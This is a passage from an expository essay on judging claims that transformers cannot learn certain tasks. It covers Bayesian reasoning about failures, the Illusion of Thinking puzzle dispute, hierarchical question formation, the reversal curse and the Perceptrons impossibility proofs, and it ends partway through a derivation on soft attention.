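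It would be a mistake, though, to deny that a network has a capacity just because it succeeds in a way that isn't recognisably human. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists this mistake as another form of anthropocentric bias. A critic who suspects a shortcut should change the inputs so that the shortcut gives wrong answers, then test again.

Even a genuine success shows only that the task is possible for the architecture. If one training run in a thousand produces a transformer that computes parity, the claim that no transformer can do so is false, but the next one trained will almost certainly fail.

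### How much does a failure count?

Failures do provide some evidence of impossibility, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Take even odds, before any testing, that parity is impossible for transformers. Assume that if it is possible, each model still fails with probability 0.8, perhaps because few developers train for it. If it is impossible, every model fails. After n independent failures, the probability of impossibility is

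P(impossible | n failures) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n) = 1 / (1 + 0.8^n)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible for the architecture, and that if it is possible, each model tested still has an 80% chance of failing. Five independent failures then raise the probability that the task is impossible to about 75%. If all five models fail for one shared reason, such as the same tokeniser, they count as a single failure and raise it to only about 56%. It would take 14 independent failures to pass 95%, and public models are rarely independent.

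The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.8:

| Chance that a model fails even though the task is possible | Impossibility after one failure | After five independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.8 | 55.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.3% | 99.97% |

One failure on a test that most capable designs would pass is stronger evidence that the architecture can't do the task than five failures on a test that most of them would fail.

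"Impossible" could mean that no weights solve parity, so the task is inexpressible, or that such weights exist but no training run finds them, so it is expressible but not learnable. Every trained model fails in both cases. Suppose the prior probabilities are 50% that the task is inexpressible, 25% that it is expressible but not learnable, and 25% that it is learnable but each trained model has a 0.8 chance of failing. Five independent failures raise the probability that it is inexpressible to about 60%. Further failures can never raise it above two-thirds, because they are equally certain whether the task is inexpressible or just not learnable.

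An obvious objection is that this reasoning excuses any failure. A defender of transformers can always blame the prompt, then the training data, then the size of the model, so no experiment will ever count as evidence against the architecture.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. By this standard, a model's failure supports the claim that it lacks the ability in proportion to how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Mayo does not assign prior probabilities to hypotheses, so the table above does not follow her method, but its first column captures a similar idea, because a test is more severe when a capable system is less likely to fail it.

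Severe testing also requires anyone who defends the architecture to name the obstacle they think caused the failure, so that the tester can remove it and try again. If the model still fails, that obstacle can't explain the new failure, which is therefore stronger evidence that the task is impossible for the architecture.

Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which do not learn to speak when raised among English speakers, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than a failure to speak, because the researchers had removed the most obvious obstacle.

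Firestone's example from machine learning is an experiment by Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre. They trained nine convolutional networks, which process images by scanning them with small filters, on simple questions about drawn shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

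This is a much more severe test than giving a new task to nine pretrained models. The networks had trained on the task itself, and their success on the other questions makes it unlikely that the image format or the way of answering caused the failure. Even so, Firestone draws a conclusion only about "these machine-learning implementations" and allows that some other test might reveal the ability. A footnote mentions that other researchers had found an inefficient, brute-force architectural solution.

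### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A well-known dispute about language models shows how these distinctions work in practice. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The team, at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

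- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty cell. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
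- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some puzzle size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. As puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

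"The Illusion of Thinking" does not claim that transformers are incapable of solving the puzzles. But its use of the word "fundamental" suggests more than a poor score, and the sample was narrow. Two of the five models in the main comparison were the same model, o3-mini, at different effort settings. Another was a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1, which was also in the sample.

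Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Its objections are all to inferring that a model has not acquired an ability because it did not display it. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet the models scored zero for not finding one. The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the simulator accepted either. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit in the allowed output. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000.

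Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of that limit, and suggested that they chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models' accuracy was very high, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

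In a revised version that November, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023. A model that makes an illegal move at step 40 has not run out of space or stopped early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports them with a rerun of Tower of Hanoi on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, in which no answer hit the limit of 30,000 tokens.

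They also checked whether random sampling of tokens caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token. It did slightly worse that way, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. The objection about output limits does not explain the failures at eight to ten disks. Lawsen's programming test shows a different ability from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake. The result may also reflect memorisation because, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

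The models did not show that they could list long solutions, and their early errors are good evidence that they had not reliably learned to. Neither side's experiments show much about whether a transformer could learn to, since nobody trained a model on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suspect that the models did so badly at River Crossing because the web contains few examples of its larger versions, which would be a limitation of the training data rather than of transformers.

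### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy on larger puzzles when they have to produce a whole solution. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small versions but dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

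A steep fall in accuracy is not a severe test of the claim that a model lacks the algorithm. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt drop as a sign that the models match patterns, because they think genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse only gradually. But by their own formula, a model that gets each move right with probability p completes L moves with probability p^L. With p = 0.995, that is 86% for five disks, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. A system that follows the right algorithm but slips once in 200 moves would therefore also appear to collapse.

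Success at other hard tasks doesn't settle the question either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the reported collapse with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in one attempt in May 2026. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such models cannot reason at all. But a model could be good at writing mathematical proofs and bad at listing a thousand disk moves without an error.

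*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports the strongest success on one of the original puzzles, Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the solution strategy and split the work into many separate calls. In each call, the model sees only the current board and predicts the next move and the resulting board. If repeated predictions disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and a vote decides. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Shojaee and colleagues had reported collapse at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves.

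The two results are not directly comparable. An outside program kept track of the board and counted the votes, and each 17-checker solution used about 43 million tokens. The experiment shows that the model can perform the individual steps well enough for a larger system to solve the puzzle, but not that it could write out the whole solution in one response. The newest models in these two studies date from late 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

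Pushkin and Abbé also recorded where the errors occurred. Most steps in Checker Jumping caused almost no trouble, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few. Repeating such a step and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The difficult steps mostly differed between models. If the architecture made a step impossible, all the models should fail at it, so this pattern counts against an explanation that applies to every transformer.

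The two models made similar kinds of error, however. At its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker from a long run of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one to a long run of blue ones. Pushkin and Abbé link these errors to transformers' known difficulty in copying long runs of identical symbols. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, but they have not yet tried it.

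## Have earlier claims that transformers cannot learn something held up?

Other researchers have retested some claims about what transformers fail to learn, using different models, data and training methods. Two of these claims have an unusually full record of such tests. One is that transformers do not prefer grammatical rules based on sentence structure when simpler rules also fit their training data. The other is that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Later experiments reproduced both failures, but they also produced transformers that succeed.

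### Which verb moves?

An English speaker turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "can", to the front. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" At least two rules give this result:

- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause.

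The hierarchical rule correctly turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule turns it into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Noam Chomsky argued that children follow the hierarchical rule although they rarely hear questions that would rule out the linear one. This suggests that people have an inborn bias towards hierarchical rules.

Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen built a test for neural networks around this argument. The network trains on 100,000 examples from a small artificial grammar. In half of them it turns a statement into a question, and these questions all fit both rules. In the other half it copies a statement. The copied statements include sentences like "The dog that can swim will bark", so the training data contains this structure but never the matching question. The network is then tested on those missing questions.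 A network that follows the linear rule gets all the ordinary questions right and all the test questions wrong. Because networks often garble the rest of the sentence, researchers usually check only the first word, which shows which auxiliary moved.

The test measures which rule a network adopts when its training data fit more than one. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) added to the training data 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, and a small transformer then mastered the test within a few thousand training steps. So failing the test after training on the original, ambiguous data isn't evidence that transformers can't express or learn the rule.

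In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) gave the test to three-layer encoder-decoder transformers and several kinds of recurrent network. They trained ten seeds of each and ended training once accuracy on ordinary held-out examples stopped improving (early stopping). Every kind of network averaged at least 95% on ordinary questions. On the test questions, the transformers' median accuracy for the first word was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds, while one recurrent design reached 32.9%. The transformers also favoured linear rules when they had to change a verb's tense, insert "not", or work out whom "himself" refers to.

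Petty and Frank found no evidence that the transformer architecture has a useful syntactic bias. They attributed transformers' good scores on grammar benchmarks mainly to enormous training sets.

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) examined that explanation with pretrained models. T5 and BART, two encoder-decoder transformers, and the multilingual version of each were fine-tuned on the ambiguous questions. T5 moved the right auxiliary in 87% of the English test questions, BART in 96%, multilingual T5 in 99% and multilingual BART in 59%. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch did so in 7%.

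The pretrained models were also much bigger, so Mueller and colleagues replaced their weights with random ones and trained them for up to 500 passes through the question data. Even at their best point in training, none of these models moved the right auxiliary more than half the time in English, and they almost never produced a fully correct question. The preference for hierarchy therefore came from pretraining.

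Multilingual T5 probably didn't learn this by seeing the answers in its training data. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from that data and found 13 places where a statement with two auxiliaries appeared next to its question form. All 13 pairs fitted the linear rule. The researchers estimated that the full English training data contained about two pairs that contradict the rule.

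### Training past the usual stopping point

By 2022 the evidence seemed to show that transformers learn to prefer hierarchy only from large amounts of natural text. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* by training small decoder-only transformers from scratch. They tested depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten seeds at each depth, and trained each model for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on ordinary questions had levelled off.

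At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions rose from below 40% when early stopping would have ended training to just under 90% by the end. In the tense task it rose from below 50% to just under 80%, and several seeds came close to perfect scores. Murty and colleagues call this delayed improvement "structural grokking", after "grokking", the established term for when a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

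Depth also mattered. In Murty and colleagues' tests, most seeds passed 80% accuracy at some point in models of middle depth, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest models. They also measured how closely each network's computation resembled one that combines words along the branches of a tree, and the score was highest at the most successful depth. Two other measures, the size of the weights and how narrowly attention focuses, grew at every depth and didn't predict success.

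Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to early stopping and to models that were too shallow or too deep. But ten layers is not too deep in general, since the T5 and BART models that succeeded after pretraining have 12 layers. The best depth probably depends on the data, and these experiments give no reason to think it would be the same for a model trained on trillions of words.

### Was the 2021 result wrong?

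Early stopping can't explain every failure. Mueller and colleagues trained their randomised models for up to 500 passes through the data. In Ahuja and colleagues' repeat of Murty's experiment, 300,000 steps amounted to only 24 passes.

Ahuja and colleagues pointed to another difference, which earlier papers had not discussed. Let s₁, …, s_n be the tokens of a statement followed by its question. Training minimises

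L = −Σ log p(s_i | s₁, …, s_{i−1})

but the sum covers different tokens in different experiments. Murty's models learned by language modelling, where the sum runs over all the tokens, so they also had to predict the words of the statement. Petty and Frank used a sequence-to-sequence objective, where the sum covers only the question and the network simply receives the statement as input.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling did well on every task. It averaged about 75% on the English test questions, and some seeds reached 100%. The sequence-to-sequence models still failed these questions after 300,000 steps. Ahuja and colleagues then tried 2 to 16 layers, along with different widths and numbers of attention heads, but no setting closed the gap.

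The sequence-to-sequence models also had an encoder, so that comparison changes the architecture along with the objective. A cleaner comparison kept the decoder and the causal mask and only left the statement's tokens out of the loss. At the standard depth, these models did worse than full language models. With 12 layers they averaged 60%, and three of the five seeds scored 100%. The objective therefore affects how often a transformer learns the hierarchical rule, but a transformer can learn the rule without being trained to predict the statement.

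A recurrent network behaved much like the transformers. It followed the hierarchical rule when Ahuja and colleagues trained it by language modelling, but not when they used the sequence-to-sequence objective. In this test, the training objective made more difference than whether the network used attention or recurrence.

Petty and Frank's measurements have held up for the kind of model they trained, but the general claim in their title, "Transformers generalize linearly", has not. The title doesn't mention that the models had an encoder, a particular training objective, a small size and no pretraining, and transformers that differ in some of these respects often generalise hierarchically. Petty and Frank also noted that their result agreed with proofs that transformers have limited expressive power. But later transformers of modest size solved the same questions, so the failure was not due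 to a limit on what transformers can compute.

The correction was also too broad. Murty and colleagues attributed the failures of sequence-to-sequence models to early stopping and depth because training longer and choosing a better depth had helped their own language models. When Ahuja and colleagues made the same changes to sequence-to-sequence models, they still failed.

### Fifty seeds, two rules

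Ahuja and colleagues also examined a language model after 15,000 training steps, when it got 30% of the test questions right. When they switched off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights, the smaller network that remained got every test question right. When they switched off a different set of heads, the remaining network got every test question wrong but still answered ordinary questions perfectly. They found neither kind of network when they applied the same procedure to models with random weights. So the half-trained model already contained working versions of both rules, and its score of 30% reflected competition between them.

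Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, investigated what determines which rule a model learns. They trained six-layer language models on several versions of the data, using 50 random seeds for each. The biggest influence was centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "The dog that can swim will bark". In the question task, such sentences can appear only among the statements to be copied. When Qin and colleagues removed them, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

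They explain this by the demands of predicting the next word. To predict "bark" in "The dogs that chase the cat bark", a language model has to match the verb to "dogs" rather than the nearer "cat", and tracking sentence structure is an efficient way to do that. The explanation also fits the finding about objectives, because a sequence-to-sequence model receives the whole statement and can copy it word by word, so it has less need to match each verb to its noun.

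In many runs, accuracy on the test questions swung up and down throughout training, even though accuracy on ordinary questions was perfect and steady. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The stable runs all ended at either 100% or 0% on the test questions, whatever the mixture of sentences, and the unstable ones finished in between. With some mixtures, the same architecture and data produced both outcomes, depending only on the seed.

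An average over seeds can then describe none of the models. If five runs score 100% and five score 0%, the average is 50%, a score that no model got. Small samples are also risky. If each model were equally likely to learn either rule, three models would all learn the same one a quarter of the time, and a researcher who trained only those three might report a consistent property of transformers. Petty and Frank's ten seeds did agree almost perfectly, which is good evidence about their training recipe but not about others.

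The variety of the data also affected stability. With fewer than five different sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements, the models memorised those structures and could not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues caution that these results come from artificial data and may not apply to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once.

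### Learning from what children hear

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, replaced the artificial sentences with transcripts of adults talking to children. Their training set had about 8.5 million words, fewer than the 10 to 33 million that an American child hears by age three. They trained four-layer transformers and two-layer LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) to predict the next word, using ten seeds for each architecture.

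To find out which rule the models had learned, Yedetore and colleagues gave them six versions of each question and recorded which one each model assigned the highest probability. The versions differed in which auxiliary stood at the front and which, if any, was missing from its original place. Two of the six follow from rules that depend only on hierarchical structure. The transformers ranked one of these two highest 27% of the time and the LSTMs 26%, both below the one-third expected from random choice.

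In a further experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions by training on 10,870 pairs from the transcripts. They almost always chose the right first word on ordinary held-out pairs. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different questions, the models followed the linear rule more often. Training first on next-word prediction made the LSTMs follow the hierarchical rule slightly more often and the transformers less often.

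These transformers had the objective and roughly the depth that worked for Murty and colleagues, so neither is enough by itself. The data may explain the difference. Sentences addressed to children average about five words, which leaves little room for one clause inside another, and Qin and colleagues found no hierarchical learning without sentences that contain embedded clauses. The length of training may also explain it, since the main experiments did not vary it. The failure is therefore compatible with the success of Murty and colleagues, but it is a reason not to replace "transformers generalise linearly" with "transformers generalise hierarchically".

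Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learning grammar from text as children do requires stronger biases than LSTMs and transformers have. They acknowledge that another general-purpose learner might succeed, but lean towards the view that only a learner with a built-in hierarchical bias could, because LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose models of language available. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two architectures, each tested in one chosen configuration. Children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations, whereas the networks had only text.

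### "A is B" and "B is A"

The other claim is about recalling facts in reverse. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that language models often can't. They invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of a fictitious film, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on sentences about them. The name always came first for some facts and the description for others, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

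The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could supply the name for a description 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. When the name had come first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training set, for all four GPT-3 sizes and all three seeds at each size.

Berglund and colleagues tried to help the models succeed by varying the training settings, enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, rewriting the facts as questions and answers, and including other facts in both orders so that the models could learn that facts are reversible. None of these changes helped. But the models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so their difficulty was in retrieving it from their weights in the other direction, not in the logic.

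To test whether this happens with facts about real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time. When given the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 pairs, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals.

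The paper's claim covers only autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, although its subtitle refers to "LLMs". A footnote specifies transformers such as GPT-3 and Llama-1. Berglund and colleagues noted that a negative result is difficult to prove, since some untried setting might avoid the problem. They left open whether other kinds of language model have it.

### From the architecture to the objective

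As *DiffER* (2026) points out, most explanations of the reversal curse came from autoregressive models, so they could not show whether it was an inherent limit or a by-product of autoregressive training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early answer using GLM, a transformer that can learn either by next-token prediction or by blank infilling, in which the model restores a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides.

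Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM on sentences that gave the invented celebrities' names before their descriptions, then gave it the descriptions and asked for the names. After next-token training, the 2-billion- and 10-billion-parameter versions both scored 0%, as did two Llama models. After blank infilling, the GLM versions scored 88% and 74%. The two methods taught the facts in their original order about equally well, so the difference wasn't due to better overall memorisation. A similar method raised Llama's score on reversed facts by about 70 percentage points.

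However, blank infilling also changes the attention mask, since the model can attend to words after the gap. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the mask.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the problem in terms of probability. The probability of a two-token text can be written in two equivalent ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂)

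Next-token prediction trains a network to compute the factors in the middle expression. The factors on the right follow from them mathematically, but the network isn't trained to compute those. In principle, a program could recover the missing name by running the model once for each candidate and choosing the name that makes the description most probable, but a model that has to answer directly can't do this. A text of D tokens has D! such factorisations, one for each order of prediction, and ordinary training covers only one.

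If this is right, a model trained to predict tokens in many orders should avoid the curse. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with invented pairs of keys and values. Next-token models always recovered the value from the key but never recovered the key from the value. Models trained to restore hidden tokens, with the hidden share varying randomly between 0% and 100%, did both perfectly. Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used the same architecture for every objective, which is better evidence against an architectural explanation than a comparison of GPT-style models with BERT-style ones.

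Hiding tokens is not always enough. Models trained with a fixed share of tokens hidden, as in BERT, got only about a fifth of the pairs right in either direction. One reason is that a name may be longer than the hidden stretch, so the model can rely on the visible part of the name and never learns to produce the whole name from the description.

The gains also shrank on more realistic material. In 10,000 invented biographies, the random-share models named a person from a birth date 68% of the time, against 0% for next-token models. They kept improving long after mastering the original direction, much as Murty's models did with questions. But on facts from Wikipedia, the small random-share model scored only 7.9% in reverse, against 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size, and it did worse in the original direction.

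The same objective also helped with a simple planning task, in which a model sees several paths leading from one point and must give the path to a stated goal. Next-token models picked the right path half the time, no better than guessing, while the random-share model picked it every time.

Changing the training data also works, even with the same objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, keeping units such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks. Keeping names intact is important, because Kitouni and colleagues found no benefit from reversing text token by token. That method turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", and a model trained only on the reversed name has not been trained to produce the name in its normal order.

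Changing either the objective or the data can therefore reduce the curse in a transformer. The claim has held up as Berglund and colleagues stated it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of it under simplifying assumptions, in which a model trained on facts in one order gives the correct answer to a reversed question no higher a score than any wrong answer. The broader interpretation of the curse as a limit of transformers, or of language models in general, has failed.

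### Why the architecture still matters

Masked-diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens, suffer much less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that the usual explanation, the models' training objective, is incomplete. When A is hidden in "A is B", the model learns to restore A from a B that comes after the gap. In the reversed question, "B is …", B comes before the gap. The objective alone doesn't explain why training on one order should help with the other.

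Jeon and colleagues analysed a transformer with one attention layer. When the model fills a gap at position i and B stands at position j, B adds this amount to the score for A:

α_ij × Y_{A,B}

Here α_ij is the attention weight from the gap to B, and Y_{A,B} measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A. With rotary positional encoding, position affects queries and keys but not values, so it changes α_ij but not Y_{A,B}. Jeon and colleagues prove that each training step on "… is B" increases Y_{A,B}, and the model can use the same stored number when B comes first.

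This helps only if the gap also attends to B in the new arrangement. Under a statistical assumption about queries and keys, they prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated, with a correlation of at least about 0.34 for distances up to 50 tokens. They call the assumption an idealisation that nobody has established for practical models. Still, their experiments with one-layer models and two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, agree with the theory.

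The positional encoding of the 2017 transformer adds a position vector to each token, which makes the values depend on position too, so the model no longer has one stored number that works for both arrangements. When Jeon and colleagues changed the positional encoding in their small models, the transfer to reversed questions changed as the theory predicts. So the training objective provides the practice, but the positional encoding affects how far that practice transfers to reversed questions. Diffusion models still show some of the reversal curse, and *DiffER* proposes a training method to reduce it.

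### Two directions, stored separately

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, April 2026) found little evidence that a model able to answer in both directions has learned that "A is B" and "B is A" are the same fact. It compared two training methods. One was BERT-style masking with attention in both directions. The other kept an ordinary decoder with its causal mask but preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to supply the missing words while predicting the next token.

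They then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the entity that the reversed question asks for. The table gives accuracy on reversed facts.

| Facts | BERT-style masking | Decoder with a masked copy | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

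Attention in both directions therefore doesn't solve the problem, since BERT-style models with full attention failed completely when they never had to predict A. It isn't strictly necessary either, since the decoder with a causal mask succeeded to some extent. These results largely resolve the uncertainty left by Lv's experiment. Practice at predicting A doesn't guarantee success, though, because on the simple relations BERT-style models succeeded reliably only if the program sometimes hid B as well.

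Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states when answering in each direction and found that they were far apart. If a network stored one fact that it could use both ways, the two states should be more alike than those for unrelated facts. Using a simple classifier, they also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse that differed from the steps between other facts. A non-linear connection could still exist, but the results suggest that the networks store each fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

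This is consistent with Jeon's theory, in which two arrangements share a stored number. That number is always the evidence that B provides for A, wherever B stands in the sentence. The evidence that A provides for B is a different number, Y_{B,A}, which a model learns by predicting B. In both accounts, a model can answer with A only if it has been trained to predict A.

### Current models

There is little evidence on recent models. The newest next-token model in these experiments is the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025. After ordinary next-token training, it scored close to 0% on reversed facts, which is consistent with the results for GPT-3 and Llama-1. No experiment described here suggests that a larger next-token model would do better, but a model this small is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

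Asking one of those models who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is would not settle the matter. The example has become well known, so newer training data probably contain the fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expected this for popular facts in general, and thought the curse would remain visible mainly for facts that texts rarely mention in reverse. A chatbot may also search the web, or list actors and name each one's mother before it answers, which lets it use the facts in the order in which it was trained on them. A proper test would fine-tune the model on invented facts in one order and then require an immediate answer in the other. For closed models, only the developer or someone with fine-tuning access can run this test.

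## What do impossibility proofs establish about transformers?

Unlike tests of particular models, a proof can cover every network in a class, including networks that nobody will ever train. But the proof's assumptions define that class, and the networks people care about may fall outside it, as happened with a famous set of proofs almost fifty years before the first transformer.

### One layer and many

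In their 1969 book "Perceptrons", Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied networks with many detectors, each of which receives part of the input, such as a few dots of an image. The network multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights.

Take parity for two binary digits, with one detector for each. The network should answer "yes" to 10 and 01 and "no" to 00 and 11. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, this requires

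w₁ > t, w₂ > t, 0 ≤ t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no training run could find any.

Minsky and Papert proved that for n digits, at least one detector must take all n as input, and such a detector could do the whole task itself. If no detector takes more than k digits as input, the weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the digits. The right answer doesn't depend on the order of the digits, so we can average this polynomial over all orders. The result is a polynomial in m, the number of ones, and its degree is still at most k. It has to be above the threshold when m is odd and no higher than the threshold when m is even, so it must switch sides n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can do that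 at most k times, so k is at least n.

These theorems are still true, but Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Researchers already knew that several layers of threshold units can compute any function of binary digits, but they had no good way to train such networks.

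Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the later decline in neural-network research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train networks with a middle layer on small versions of parity. In a 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert questioned whether such demonstrations would scale up. The book's theorem covered only one layer, so anyone who had read it as a proof about neural networks in general was guessing about the rest.

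### Why one digit is hard to notice

A person can solve parity, which theorists write as PARITY, by reading from left to right and tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. For 0110, the count starts even, stays even after the first 0, becomes odd, becomes even again, and stays even. A transformer that must answer immediately can't go through a long string this way, because it has a fixed number of layers. It also must take every digit into account, since changing any one of them reverses the right answer.

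Michael Hahn used this second property in his 2020 paper "Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models". He proved separate results for two kinds of attention.

With hard attention, each head takes its value only from the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that some of the digits can be fixed so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining free digits, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, at least one free digit therefore has no effect on the output. Changing that digit reverses the right answer but not the network's answer, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings.

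Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weights over all positions. If every attention score lies between −B and B, the largest weight that any of n tokens can receive is

e^B / (n e^−B) = e^(2B) / n

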